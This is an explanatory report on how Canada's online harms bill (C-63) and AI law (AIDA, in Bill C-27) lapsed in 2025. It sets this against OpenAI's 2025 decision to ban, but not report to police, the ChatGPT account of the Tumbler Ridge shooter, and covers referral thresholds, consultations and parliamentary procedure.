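# Canada's stalled AI and online harms laws and the Tumbler Ridge OpenAI case

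## The shooting, the banned ChatGPT account and how Canada makes law

In June 2025 OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, closed the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, because of what the user had written about violence. Staff considered telling the police, but the company decided not to. It made that decision alone, using a test it had written. On 10 February 2026 the same user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in the town.

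Canadian law allowed a private company to make that choice. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, pointed out in Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform police. Under federal privacy law, a company "may" pass personal information to the authorities if it believes there is a risk of significant harm, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, but it does not have to. So when the decision became public, ten days after the shooting, the federal government had to consider whether Parliament should write a rule. Its two earlier bills to regulate online platforms and AI had lapsed in January 2025.

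### From the flagged account to the disclosure

In June 2025, the automated systems that scan ChatGPT use for breaches of OpenAI's usage policies flagged Van Rootselaar's account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" (BetaKit, *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published ten months after the ban, lists classifiers (models that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the tools the company uses for this scanning.

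The case then went to human reviewers, and OpenAI banned the account that month without contacting the police. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policies and whether the account warranted referral to law enforcement, as O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to the federal AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI concluded that the user had broken the policies but that the account did not warrant a referral.

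OpenAI has confirmed all of that. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, is the main source for what happened inside the company between the flag and the decision. According to those people, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some of them read the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

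OpenAI confirmed in its February statements that staff had considered a referral, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reported. It did not confirm how many people took part or that anyone had pressed for a report. If only the confirmed part is right, reviewers applied a test and decided the case did not meet it. If the Journal's sources are right as well, some employees who knew the case thought the police should be told, and people senior to them disagreed. Plaintiffs who sued OpenAI in September 2026 allege that its global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon.

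After the ban, Van Rootselaar used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users failed to detect. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after Van Rootselaar's name had become public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. At least 25 other people were hurt. Police already knew her from mental-health calls. The town has about 2,700 people, and the attack was Canada's deadliest since 2020, according to the Associated Press article *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026).

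OpenAI happened to have meetings with the British Columbia government that day and the next, about regulation and possibly opening an office. Premier David Eby gave reporters the times, which CJME published. Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for AI, met the company at about 1:30 p.m. on 10 February, shortly before police announced an active shooter. Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met its representatives on 11 February, a couple of hours after police had named Van Rootselaar. OpenAI raised no concern at either meeting, Eby said. Its silence at the first proves little, since news of the attack was not yet out, but its silence at the second is harder to explain, unless its representatives there did not know what their colleagues knew.

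On 12 February OpenAI asked Sali how to reach the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force that also polices most of British Columbia. The province passed the request to its director of policing, who put the two in touch, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). OpenAI says it "proactively" contacted the RCMP after learning of the shooting, which is consistent with this account. But OpenAI probably had no established channel to the RCMP if it had to ask the premier's office for a contact, and in a letter two weeks later O'Leary promised to set one up.

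The public learned of the banned account on Friday 20 February, when the Journal published its story and OpenAI confirmed the main facts. An RCMP spokesman, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark, confirmed the same day that OpenAI had contacted police after the shootings.

### The referral threshold

OpenAI told 1130 NewsRadio, among others, that a user's conversation had to show "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" before the company would refer it to police (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*). This referral threshold requires the risk to be both imminent and credible, so a threat that reviewers find entirely believable does not meet it if there is no sign that it is close.

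OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), posted on 26 August, gives a slightly different version of the test. It omits the word "credible" and requires only "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI "may refer" a case that meets this test, so it could also choose not to. The post excluded users who threatened only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. Because OpenAI published it two months after the ban, the wording in force in June 2025 is known only from the company's later account.

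O'Leary described the finding even more narrowly: OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Planning is a stricter test than risk, since someone who spends days writing out shooting scenarios may well be a risk without having planned anything a reviewer could point to. O'Leary partly conceded this, writing that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the same account under them if it found it today.

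OpenAI needed much less reason to close an account than to report a user. A breach of its usage policies was enough for a ban, so it would remove a wide range of users without reporting them, and Van Rootselaar was one of these. Laidlaw suspected that the company had been worried about a general threat but had no sign that it was imminent, and thought police should look into real concerns of that kind.

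OpenAI said it set a high bar for reporting users to police because false alarms can do harm. It told 1130 NewsRadio that officers turning up unannounced at a user's home can cause distress, and that reporting users also raises privacy concerns. OpenAI, which closed Van Rootselaar's account when she was 17, emphasized the effects on young people and their families in its comments to BetaKit.

It is tempting to say that events proved the June decision wrong, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since apologised for it, as DW reported. But a wrong result could come from reviewers misapplying the test or from their applying a bad test correctly, and in February 2026 outsiders had no means of telling which. OpenAI had given the chat logs to neither the government nor the public. (It has since lost a bid to keep them secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler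 Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.)

The timing gives some support to the second explanation. Almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack. US prosecutors, who charged a Washington State man with conspiracy in October 2026, allege that he and Van Rootselaar discussed preparations starting in November 2025. If she had no fixed plan in June, a test of imminence would have kept the case from the police however carefully reviewers applied it. That partly excuses the reviewers, but it doesn't justify the test, because a person's intentions can be serious long before an attack is close.

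### How a federal bill becomes law

Replacing a company's threshold with a legal one requires an Act, and Canadian Acts take a long time to pass. The federal Parliament has two houses, the elected House of Commons and the appointed Senate, and both must pass a bill in identical words. Most government bills start in the Commons and are labelled with the letter C and a number. The numbering restarts each session, so Bill C-34 of 2026 has a lower number than Bill C-63, which came two years earlier.

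Each house gives a bill three readings. At first reading in the Commons, a minister introduces the bill without debate. At second reading, members debate the principle of the bill and vote on it. If they approve it, the bill goes to a committee, a small group of members from several parties. The committee questions ministers, companies and outside experts, then goes through the text clause by clause and makes changes where a majority agrees. In the Commons, the whole House then considers the committee's version at report stage, where members can propose further amendments. The last vote comes at third reading. The Senate then follows much the same process, and if senators amend the bill, the Commons has to consider their changes. Once both houses agree, the Governor General, who represents the monarch, gives royal assent and the bill becomes an Act.

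All of this has to happen before the session ends, and the prime minister largely controls when that is. On the prime minister's advice, the Governor General can prorogue Parliament, which closes the session, or dissolve it, which leads to an election. In both cases, government bills that have not received royal assent lapse. Canadians say such a bill "died on the Order Paper", a reference to the document that lists the House's pending business. After a prorogation, the Commons can agree to resume a bill at the stage it had reached, but after a dissolution, a government that still wants the law must start again with a new bill at first reading.

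A bill can therefore fail without being voted down. Two proposed laws failed this way when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025: the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63), on harmful content on social media, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA, part of Bill C-27), Canada's first attempt at a general AI law. An election followed that spring.

Royal assent may not settle much either. Acts of this kind often state a duty in general terms and leave the details to regulations, which the cabinet or a regulator makes later under powers in the Act. The government normally publishes draft regulations in its official journal, the *Canada Gazette*, and takes comments before issuing the final version. Parliament can also let the cabinet choose when parts of an Act take effect. In a law on chatbots, the size of company it covers or the contents of a required report could remain undecided long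 after the last vote.

The Constitution Act, 1867 also limits which government may act. It gives the federal Parliament power over criminal law and trade that crosses provincial or national borders. The provinces have power over "property and civil rights", which covers contracts and most private lawsuits, and they also run schools, hospitals and the administration of justice. Both levels of government regulate some subjects. A federal privacy statute covers private companies in much of the country, but British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec have their own. A federal force polices Tumbler Ridge under contract to the province. British Columbia thus had some powers it could have used after the shooting, but Eby asked Ottawa to set a single national threshold for reporting threats, CJME reported.

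### The four ministers

No single federal minister was responsible for both AI and online harms. Evan Solomon is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation and is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, according to The Wire Report's *Solomon summons OpenAI officials over Tumbler Ridge report* (2026). He called OpenAI to Ottawa after the disclosure. Marc Miller, Minister of Canadian Identity and Culture (often still called heritage minister in news reports), is responsible for online harms. In February 2026, his department was already working with Solomon's on an online safety bill that would cover AI platforms, according to Q107.

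Sean Fraser, the Minister of Justice and Attorney General, is responsible for the Criminal Code. Gary Anandasangaree, the Minister of Public Safety, answers to Parliament for the RCMP, which would receive many of the reports if companies had to make them. A mandatory reporting rule for chatbots would have needed a place in Miller's bill, Solomon's dealings with the AI companies, a legal definition that Fraser's lawyers could defend in court, and RCMP officers with time to read the reports.

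## The online harms proposals that failed, 2021 to January 2025

In July 2021, four and a half years before the Tumbler Ridge attack, the federal government proposed that social media companies notify the RCMP of content that pointed to an imminent risk of serious harm. Critics opposed the idea, and the government dropped it before introducing the Online Harms Act (Bill C-63) in February 2024. That bill lapsed in January 2025 without a recorded vote.

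### The 2021 proposal

*Legislative Summary of Bill C-63* (Benmoussa, Chénier and colleagues, 2024), a background paper for members of Parliament, traces the plan to regulate harmful online content to 2019, when Justin Trudeau's Liberal government assigned the task to its heritage and justice ministers. The government began with the people who post hate speech. On 23 June 2021, Justice Minister David Lametti introduced Bill C-36, which would have defined hatred in the Criminal Code and allowed complaints about online hate speech under the Canadian Human Rights Act.

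The government followed with a plan for the platforms on 29 July, publishing two documents for public comment. The Government of Canada's *Discussion guide* (2021) explained the plan in plain terms and promised a bill that autumn. The plan covered large services such as Facebook, YouTube and Pornhub, but not private communications. It dealt with five kinds of content: child sexual exploitation, terrorist content, incitement to violence, hate speech, and intimate images shared without consent.

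The drafting instructions in the Government of Canada's *Technical paper* called for companies to take "all reasonable measures", including using automated systems, to find harmful content and make it inaccessible in Canada. This would have required proactive monitoring, because the duty applied even without a complaint. If a user flagged a post, the company would have had 24 hours to assess it and, if it met one of the definitions, block it in Canada.

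The government saw a risk that its one-day deadline for taking down threats could keep police from ever seeing them and push the people making them to encrypted services. It therefore proposed mandatory reporting and asked the public to comment on two versions. The narrower one would have required a company to notify the RCMP when it had reasonable grounds to suspect that content in the five categories reflected "an imminent risk of serious harm to any person or to property". The broader one would have required companies to report certain suspected crimes to police, and terrorist content and incitement to violence to the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), whether or not the harm was imminent. Cabinet would have chosen the crimes and set the level of suspicion for each. Both versions would have protected companies from lawsuits and prosecution over reports made in good faith.

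The narrower version was close to the referral threshold OpenAI later adopted, and it had the same weakness. Officials acknowledged in the guide that a company would not have to report illegal content likely to lead to violence if the violence was not imminent.

### Who objected, and why

The consultation closed on 25 September 2021 with 422 individual responses and 8,796 submissions from organised campaigns. According to the Government of Canada's summary, *What We Heard*, most respondents wanted federal rules for platforms, but few supported the plan as a whole. Civil society groups, academics and companies were mostly critical.

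Officials did not publish the submissions, and their summary uses words like "many" and "most" to describe opinion, so people outside government cannot count how many respondents held each view. People who answer consultations are also not a representative sample of the public. Still, the government had little reason to exaggerate criticism of its own plan.

Most respondents who addressed proactive monitoring thought it extremely problematic. They argued that it violated privacy and that a company filtering posts before anyone had read them would be censoring. They expected companies facing a 24-hour deadline and penalties for slowness to remove lawful posts to be safe. They added that only software could work at that speed, and that software is bad at telling a threat from a news report about one. A few respondents disagreed, and some thought 24 hours was too long for illegal sexual material.

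A majority also opposed the new reporting duties. Respondents wanted to know what "serious harm" and "reasonable grounds to suspect" meant, a complaint that better definitions might have met. They also objected in principle, saying that companies had neither the expertise nor the public mandate to judge whether a user had committed a crime, and that a duty to monitor combined with a duty to report would turn platforms into an arm of the police. They feared that users would flag posts by racial and sexual minorities more often than other posts, and that companies would then report them. They also doubted that police could find the real threats among so many reports.

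Respondents received the narrower, imminent-risk version better than the broader one, and some thought it appropriate. Respondents largely supported the aim of protecting Canadians from real-world violence that starts online, but objected mostly to the method.

Hatfield of OpenMedia, a Canadian group that campaigns on internet policy, warned in *OpenMedia’s response to the Federal Government’s ‘harmful content’ consultation* that the plan could make Canada's internet "among the most censored and surveilled in the world".

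The timing also hurt the plan. Trudeau called an election about two weeks after publishing it, as CTV News' *Clock ticking on promised but 'problematic' online harms bill* reported. The dissolution of Parliament on 15 August killed Bill C-36, and respondents resented that much of the consultation took place during the campaign. After the Liberals won, the new heritage minister, Pablo Rodriguez, promised more consultation, and the bill planned for autumn never appeared.

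### How the expert group changed the approach

In March 2022 the government appointed twelve experts in fields such as platform regulation, civil liberties and national security to redesign the plan. They met weekly that spring, and one session was entirely about the police.

Officials had largely given up on a general reporting duty before that session began. In *Session Seven*, the Government of Canada's worksheet for the meeting, they wrote that broad notification requirements were "likely not necessary". The government had wanted reports largely because rapid removal would hide evidence. That risk was smaller without a 24-hour removal deadline for everything, but reports would still raise privacy concerns and could overwhelm the police. Officials left room for a narrow duty covering the worst material, such as terrorist content that a company had already decided to remove.

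The experts discussed mandatory reporting on 27 May 2022 and did not agree. Some wanted a legal duty to report an "imminent" or "serious" risk of violence towards a particular person or group. The Government of Canada's *Summary of Session Seven* gives the example of a user who says they intend to carry out a mass shooting. Others replied that imminence and severity are subjective, or that such a duty might breach the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects free expression and privacy. A few pointed out that police could not act on all the reports they already received. Some preferred to invite companies to report voluntarily, which is how OpenAI was operating in June 2025.

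Members still disagreed about proactive monitoring at the last session, on 10 June. Some thought it could prevent a violent attack, while others thought it very hard to justify under the Charter. The group met on condition that nobody would be quoted by name, and the Government of Canada's *Concluding Workshop Summary* (2022) gives no vote counts, so it is impossible to say which side was larger.

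The members did agree on a different basis for the law, which they called a duty to act responsibly. A company would assess the risks its service created, act to reduce them, report publicly on both, and use what it learned in its next assessment. A regulator would check whether the company's systems were adequate, rather than whether it had blocked a particular post in time, as under the 2021 plan. An occasional bad post would not prove that the systems were inadequate.

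Rodriguez took these ideas to 19 roundtables between July and November 2022. Participants liked the risk-based approach but had reservations about the police. The Government of Canada's *What We Heard* report on those meetings records that many participants were also frustrated because they had reported online abuse to police and seen nothing happen. That complaint suggests that more reports would not by themselves have given people more protection, though it doesn't support leaving police out of the law altogether.

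### What Bill C-63 contained

Justice Minister Arif Virani introduced Bill C-63 on 26 February 2024. It had four main parts. Part 1 was the Online Harms Act, which adopted the duty the experts had proposed. Parts 2 and 3 amended the Criminal Code and the Canadian Human Rights Act to deal with hatred, online and offline. Part 4 updated an existing law that requires internet companies to report child sexual abuse material.

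Part 1 set out seven categories of harmful content. Five came from the 2021 plan: child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, hatred, incitement to violence, and incitement to terrorism, which now also covered violent extremism. The two new categories were posts that push a child towards self-harm and posts used to bully a child.

The bill covered social media services above a size that the cabinet would set, including livestreaming and adult sites. It left out private messages and did not require companies to search for harmful content, except that it might require measures to stop people uploading child sexual abuse material.

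Benmoussa and colleagues count four duties for companies under the bill. The duty to act responsibly required companies to reduce users' exposure to all seven kinds of content and give users ways to block people and flag posts. It also required them to publish a digital safety plan describing the risks they had found and how they had addressed them. The duty to protect children required design features that regulations would specify, such as parental controls. The duty to make certain content inaccessible kept the 24-hour deadline, but only for child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The fourth duty was to keep records showing that they complied.

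A company could therefore lawfully leave up a post inciting violence, as long as it was managing the risk. If the company removed the post, it had to keep a copy for a year in case the police needed it as evidence. The bill did not require the company to tell the police that the copy existed.

Three new bodies would run the system. A Digital Safety Commission of three to five members would write rules, investigate companies and order them to comply. It could also accredit researchers and order companies to give those researchers data. A Digital Safety Ombudsperson would help users and advocate for the public interest, but would not rule on complaints. A Digital Safety Office would staff both.

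The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its gross global revenue or $10 million, whichever was greater, without going to court. A company could avoid the fine by showing that it had taken proper care to comply. More serious misconduct, such as defying an order or misleading an inspector, could lead to prosecution and a fine of up to 8% of global revenue or $25 million, whichever was greater. The 2021 plan had set the percentages at 3% and 5%, so the government had raised the maximum fines while softening the duties.

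Part 2 would have made it a separate hate crime to commit any federal offence out of hatred for a protected group, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It would also have raised the maximum sentence for advocating genocide from five years to life. Anyone who feared that another person would commit a hate crime or spread hate propaganda could have asked a judge, with the attorney general's consent, to restrict that person in advance. The restrictions could have included an electronic tag or a curfew, and would have lasted up to a year in most cases.

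Part 3 would have revived a section of the Canadian Human Rights Act that Parliament repealed in 2013 after complaints that people were misusing it. The Canadian Human Rights Tribunal could then have ordered someone who posted hate speech to pay up to $20,000 to each victim the post identified, plus a penalty of up to $50,000.

Some critics overstated what these parts of the bill would do. Canadian judges must fit the sentence to the gravity of the crime, so a maximum of life in prison would not have meant life for a minor offence. The definition of hatred came from Supreme Court rulings and excluded speech that merely offends or humiliates. But critics were right that the bill would have let a court restrict a person who had not yet committed any crime.

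Ministers also had reason to expect the argument, because Parts 2 and 3 were substantially the same as Bill C-36, the 2021 hate speech bill. The government had spent two years fixing the platform rules and then combined them with the older bill's provisions.

### Ten months in Parliament

Second reading debate began on 7 June 2024, more than three months after the bill's introduction. Virani argued that online hatred and violence on the street could not be separated. He told the House of Commons (2024) that the man who killed six people at a Quebec City mosque in 2017 and the man who killed four members of a Muslim family in London, Ontario, in 2021 had both admitted in court to becoming radicalised online. Police had asked for a separate hate crime offence, and recorded hate crimes had risen 83% between 2019 and 2022.

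Michelle Rempel Garner, speaking for the Conservatives, the largest opposition party, replied that the bill made Canadians trade their Charter rights for security. She also objected that the details of the platform rules would take years to settle through regulation, and said a small change to the Criminal Code could deal with sexual deepfakes sooner.

Claude DeBellefeuille of the Bloc Québécois, which runs candidates only in Quebec, offered the party's help in passing Part 1 quickly if the minister split the bill and left the hate provisions for longer study. Virani refused, saying a justice minister who ignored rampant online hatred would not be doing the job.

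The House debated the bill on only one other day, 23 September. Days later, a dispute over government documents took over the House's agenda. The House had ordered the government to hand over the documents, but the government blacked out passages in some of them, and the Speaker ruled that this appeared to breach the House's privileges (its legal rights as a legislature). A privilege debate takes priority over ordinary bills, and the Conservatives kept this one going for the rest of the autumn.

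On 4 December Virani agreed to split the bill after all. Parts 1 and 4 would go ahead together, and Parts 2 and 3 would wait. The House had been gridlocked for months, as Duggan (2024) reported for the Canadian Press. Virani gave this as the main reason for the change, rather than the civil liberties objections, according to The Wire Report's *As online harms bill splits in two, advocates continue seeking amendments* (2024). He still intended to pass both halves, and urged the opposition to let the child protection measures through. In CPAC's *Justice Minister urges opposition to pass online harms protection for children*, he said social media companies had been working with his office to get the bill to committee.

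On 9 December, the justice committee started what its members called a "prestudy" (House of Commons, 2024), examining the subject of a bill that the House had not yet sent them. This could save time later, but it did not move the bill forward.

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign once the Liberals had chosen a new leader, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament on his advice. The official record, Parliament of Canada's *C-63* (2024), shows that the bill was still at second reading when the session ended that day, although some legal summaries imply that it never got past first reading. It had not reached committee. The record also lists a single bill, so the split that Virani announced never took formal effect.

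The Government of Canada's *Proposed Bill to address Online Harms* mistakenly attributes the lapse to "the dissolution of Parliament in January 2025". Parliament was dissolved on 23 March, when the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election. Until he did, it was still possible in principle for the Commons to revive the bill at second reading once it returned.

### Why it failed

Free speech objections explain the end of the 2021 plan better than the end of Bill C-63. In 2021 critics objected to the platform rules themselves, and the government rewrote those rules. By 2024 most of the anger was directed at Parts 2 and 3. OpenMedia, which had fiercely attacked the earlier plan, called the split "a huge win for Canadians" in *Now Online Harms Bill C-63 can be a win for Canada* (2024) and wanted Part 1 to succeed. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association was more guarded. It welcomed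 the split because the hate provisions would no longer overshadow Part 1, which it thought still needed close scrutiny. Neither group was trying to stop Parliament from considering platform rules.

The Conservatives preferred a different law, and their tactics blocked the House in autumn 2024, so Virani had reason to blame the opposition for the last three months of delay. But the blockade began seven months after the bill was introduced, and the government, which decides which of its bills the House debates, had given this one only two days of debate by then. The government could also have ended the privilege debate by handing over the documents, although it argued that doing so would compromise police independence and Charter rights.

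Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, blames the bill's design. He called for the removal of its hate provisions two days after it was introduced, as he recalls in *Government Finally Splits the Online Harms Bill* (2024). In *Everything All At Once*, he writes that those provisions undermined the bill for months and that no time was left by the time the government agreed to split it. The Bloc's offer is good evidence for this. The Liberals lacked a majority on their own but had one with the Bloc, so from June 2024 they probably had the votes to get some version of Part 1 through the Commons.

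Two details weaken the argument. DeBellefeuille described Part 1 as the provisions on child sexual abuse material and intimate images, but it also covered hatred, terrorism and incitement to violence, so the Bloc may have been offering to pass less than Virani wanted. A June split would also have left little time. The House rose for the summer later that month and came back in mid-September, which left roughly four weeks of sittings before the privilege debate, and the Senate would still have had to pass the bill. Splitting the bill in February, when Geist first suggested it, would have given it a much better chance.

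The government's slowness therefore mattered at least as much as the bill's design. The experts finished in June 2022, and the bill arrived twenty months later. The last consultation on the government's own list ended in January 2023, more than a year before the bill appeared. Virani defended the long preparation in the Commons, saying Canada had learned from other countries' mistakes, such as a French law that the courts struck down. His defence has some merit, since the 2021 plan showed the trouble a hurried proposal could cause. But Britain had passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023, and the European Union's Digital Services Act applied in full nine days before Virani introduced Bill C-63. If ministers had introduced Part 1 alone in early 2023, Parliament would have had more than a year and a half to pass it before the House became deadlocked.

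## The AI law that failed and the wait for another, 2022 to February 2026

The prorogation of January 2025 also killed AIDA, the proposed AI law, along with the rest of Bill C-27. AIDA had got further than the online harms bill, since the House had approved Bill C-27 at second reading and a committee had studied it, on and off, for a year. When the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened thirteen months after the prorogation, the government had still not introduced a replacement.

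### What AIDA would have done

François-Philippe Champagne, then industry minister, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. Two of its three parts dealt with privacy. They would have replaced the federal law on how companies handle personal information and created a tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions. Both repeated much of a bill that had lapsed at the 2021 election. The third part, AIDA, was new.

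Most of AIDA's duties applied to "high-impact" AI systems in trade that crossed provincial or national borders. The bill left the cabinet to set the criteria for "high-impact" later, and a company would have had to check its own system against them, according to the Library of Parliament's summary. If the system met the criteria, the company would have had to identify and reduce the risk of harm, check that its measures were working, keep records and publish a plain description of the system. Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. The company would also have had to look for biased output, meaning unjustified differences in treatment on grounds such as race or sex. It would have had to tell the minister as soon as feasible if using the system caused or was likely to cause "material harm", a term that regulations would also define.

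AIDA would have let the minister demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense and, if there was a serious risk of imminent harm, order the company to stop using the system. A company that broke the rules would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was greater. AIDA would also have made it a crime to release an AI system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about whether it was, if the harm then occurred. An individual convicted of this crime could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day.

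The minister could choose to appoint an Artificial Intelligence and Data Commissioner to do much of this work. The commissioner would be a senior official in the industry department, using whatever powers the minister delegated.

In its guide to the bill, *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, the Government of Canada defended leaving so much to regulations. It said regulations could describe the systems precisely, keep Canada in step with other countries and change as the technology did. Officials planned six months of consultation, a year of drafting, three months of comment on the drafts and three more before the rules took effect, so AIDA would come into force at least two years after royal assent. The government intended to focus on education and voluntary compliance for the first years after that.

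### The objections

Elizabeth May, the Green Party leader, complained in the Commons that the bill's central definition was circular. It called a system high-impact if it met criteria in regulations that did not yet exist, so she asked when members would know what the bill meant (openparliament.ca has the speech). Rick Perkins, a Conservative on the industry committee, went further in June 2023, objecting that the minister would define what the law covered, decide who had broken it and fine them (openparliament.ca, *House of Commons Hansard #214 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session*). He overstated this a little, since the cabinet would have set the criteria, and courts would have imposed the fines unless the cabinet later created a system of administrative penalties. But he was right that members were voting on a law without being able to know what it would cover.

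Civil liberties groups and academics had a different worry about the minister's role. In OpenMedia's *Joint letter of concern regarding the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* (2023), they told Champagne that the industry department should not police the AI industry because part of its job was to help that industry grow. They cited advice from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that a regulator with both jobs may do one of them badly and lose public trust. The government answered that AI regulation was so new that policy and enforcement had to develop together at first, under the minister's direction. That is a reasonable argument for close contact between the two, but it doesn't explain why the official in charge of enforcement had to work for the minister.

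The same signatories objected that AIDA exempted technology controlled by the defence department and the intelligence agencies. Some Conservatives thought the bill was too harsh on business. Dan Albas argued that it exposed companies to criminal charges without making clear what the offence meant, and that they would move to the United States.

The complaint about consultation had the broadest support. The government had not held a public consultation before it introduced AIDA. A group of 24 organisations and 34 individuals asked Champagne in April 2024 to withdraw the bill and start again. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) published their letter, *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024). The signatories included Amnesty International's Canadian section, the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, which is a think tank on the right, and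 a firearms research group. They noted that the Canadian Chamber of Commerce also wanted more consultation, and that the Assembly of First Nations had complained that Ottawa never consulted First Nations as governments in their own right. Champagne's officials had received extensive feedback since June 2022, and the government promised a broad consultation after royal assent, but neither gave the public a say before the bill reached Parliament.

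### The amendments of November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after Champagne introduced the bill. Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois later said the release had made AIDA outdated almost at once and asked why the government had not simply introduced a new version.

Champagne chose to amend the bill instead. On 28 November 2023 he sent the industry committee the text of his changes to AIDA, with an explanation by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), his department. The amendments replaced the empty definition of "high-impact" with a list of seven kinds of use:

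- decisions about hiring and employment
- decisions about who gets a service, and at what price
- biometric identification, and judging people's behaviour or state of mind from biometric data
- moderating and ranking content on search engines and social media
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- police work

The cabinet could add to the list or shorten it, but it would have to consider the effects on human rights and whether another law already covered the risk.

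A chatbot that answers questions about anything does not fit easily into a list of uses, so the amendments created a separate category for "general-purpose" systems, designed for many fields and purposes, including ones the developer had not thought of. Before releasing such a system, a company would have had to assess the harm that could come from any reasonably foreseeable use, take measures against it, test those measures and have an outside assessor check its compliance. After release, the company running the system would have had to keep looking for new risks, have people oversee the system and report serious incidents. The department reasoned that testing before release cannot be enough because users of these systems are encouraged to try things nobody anticipated. Any AI system that a person could mistake for a human would also have had to identify itself as AI.

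The amendments did a good deal to reduce the bill's vagueness but less to make the commissioner independent. The commissioner gained powers to investigate companies, enter their premises and test their systems, but stayed inside the industry department, and the minister kept the power to order a company to fix a problem.

The changes made the argument over consultation worse. In OpenMedia's *Advocates urge full public consultation on controversial AI legislation* (2023), published two weeks later, critics called for a full public consultation and a redraft. They objected that the 38-page package had appeared midway through the hearings. The signatories of the April 2024 letter treated the size of the changes as further proof that the original bill was badly flawed. Champagne had a partial defence on the timing, because he had outlined the changes when the hearings opened in September and,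 according to his letter, the committee had agreed to wait for the AIDA text until its hearings on AI.

Champagne also warned the committee in writing that if it failed to act now, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years".

### A year in committee

Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session*, the official record, shows how slowly the bill moved before it reached the committee. The House first debated it in November 2022, nearly five months after its introduction, and did not debate it again from late November until March. The Speaker let members vote separately on the privacy and AI parts, and both passed on 24 April 2023, one by 205 votes to 109 and the other by 203 to 112. The committee did not start its study until 26 September.

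The committee then held 34 meetings on the bill over exactly a year. By February 2024 it had heard 69 witnesses, according to Mondaq's *Download Bill C-27 timeline of developments* (2024), a chronology by the law firm Gowling WLG. In April it began reviewing the bill clause by clause. Brian Masse, the committee's member from the New Democratic Party (NDP), said more than 240 amendments had been proposed. By November the committee had considered eleven.

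The committee members could not agree on the privacy tribunal. The opposition parties feared that political appointees could overrule the Privacy Commissioner, and the government would not drop the tribunal. AIDA came last in the bill, so the committee probably never voted on any of it.

Each side accused the other of filibustering. On 26 September 2024, at the last meeting on the bill, Perkins said in a motion that Liberal members had filibustered five of the ten meetings held that spring on the clauses. He withdrew it after debate, with everyone's consent. *Regulation on the Rocks*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, quotes the motion and also Kris Klein, who runs the Canadian branch of a professional association for privacy specialists. Klein did not blame one party, having seen no member show any interest in finishing work on the bill.

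Masse made the same accusation as Perkins. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #386 of the 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2024), the record for 10 December, he said the Liberals had filibustered their own bill because they did not know what to do about the tribunal, and had then promised further amendments that never came. Kevin Lamoureux, speaking for the government, blamed Conservative obstruction but conceded that "it was not just government members" who had filibustered. Since Liberal, Conservative and New Democrat MPs all said that Liberals helped stall the bill, the claim is probably true.

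The deadlock in the House that autumn badly damaged Bill C-63, but it explains less about why Bill C-27 stalled, because C-27 was already in committee and the committee was still working. On 21 November the committee confirmed that it would deal with other business first and leave the bill aside until at least February 2025. The deadlock may still have reduced the incentive to finish the bill, since it would have been held up when it returned to the House.

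### Did bundling kill AIDA?

The Slaw column blames the bill's slow progress mainly on the decision to combine privacy and AI reform, and on Canada's unstable politics at the time. Masse says he asked Champagne in 2022 to separate the parts. The Conservatives proposed splitting the bill in three in June 2023, and that September the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) and others objected to what CCLA's *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach* called "shoehorning" AI rules into a privacy bill. Masse moved to split the bill on 10 December 2024, six days after the justice minister had agreed to split the online harms bill. Lamoureux refused, arguing that the two subjects belonged together and that separating them could prevent one from passing.

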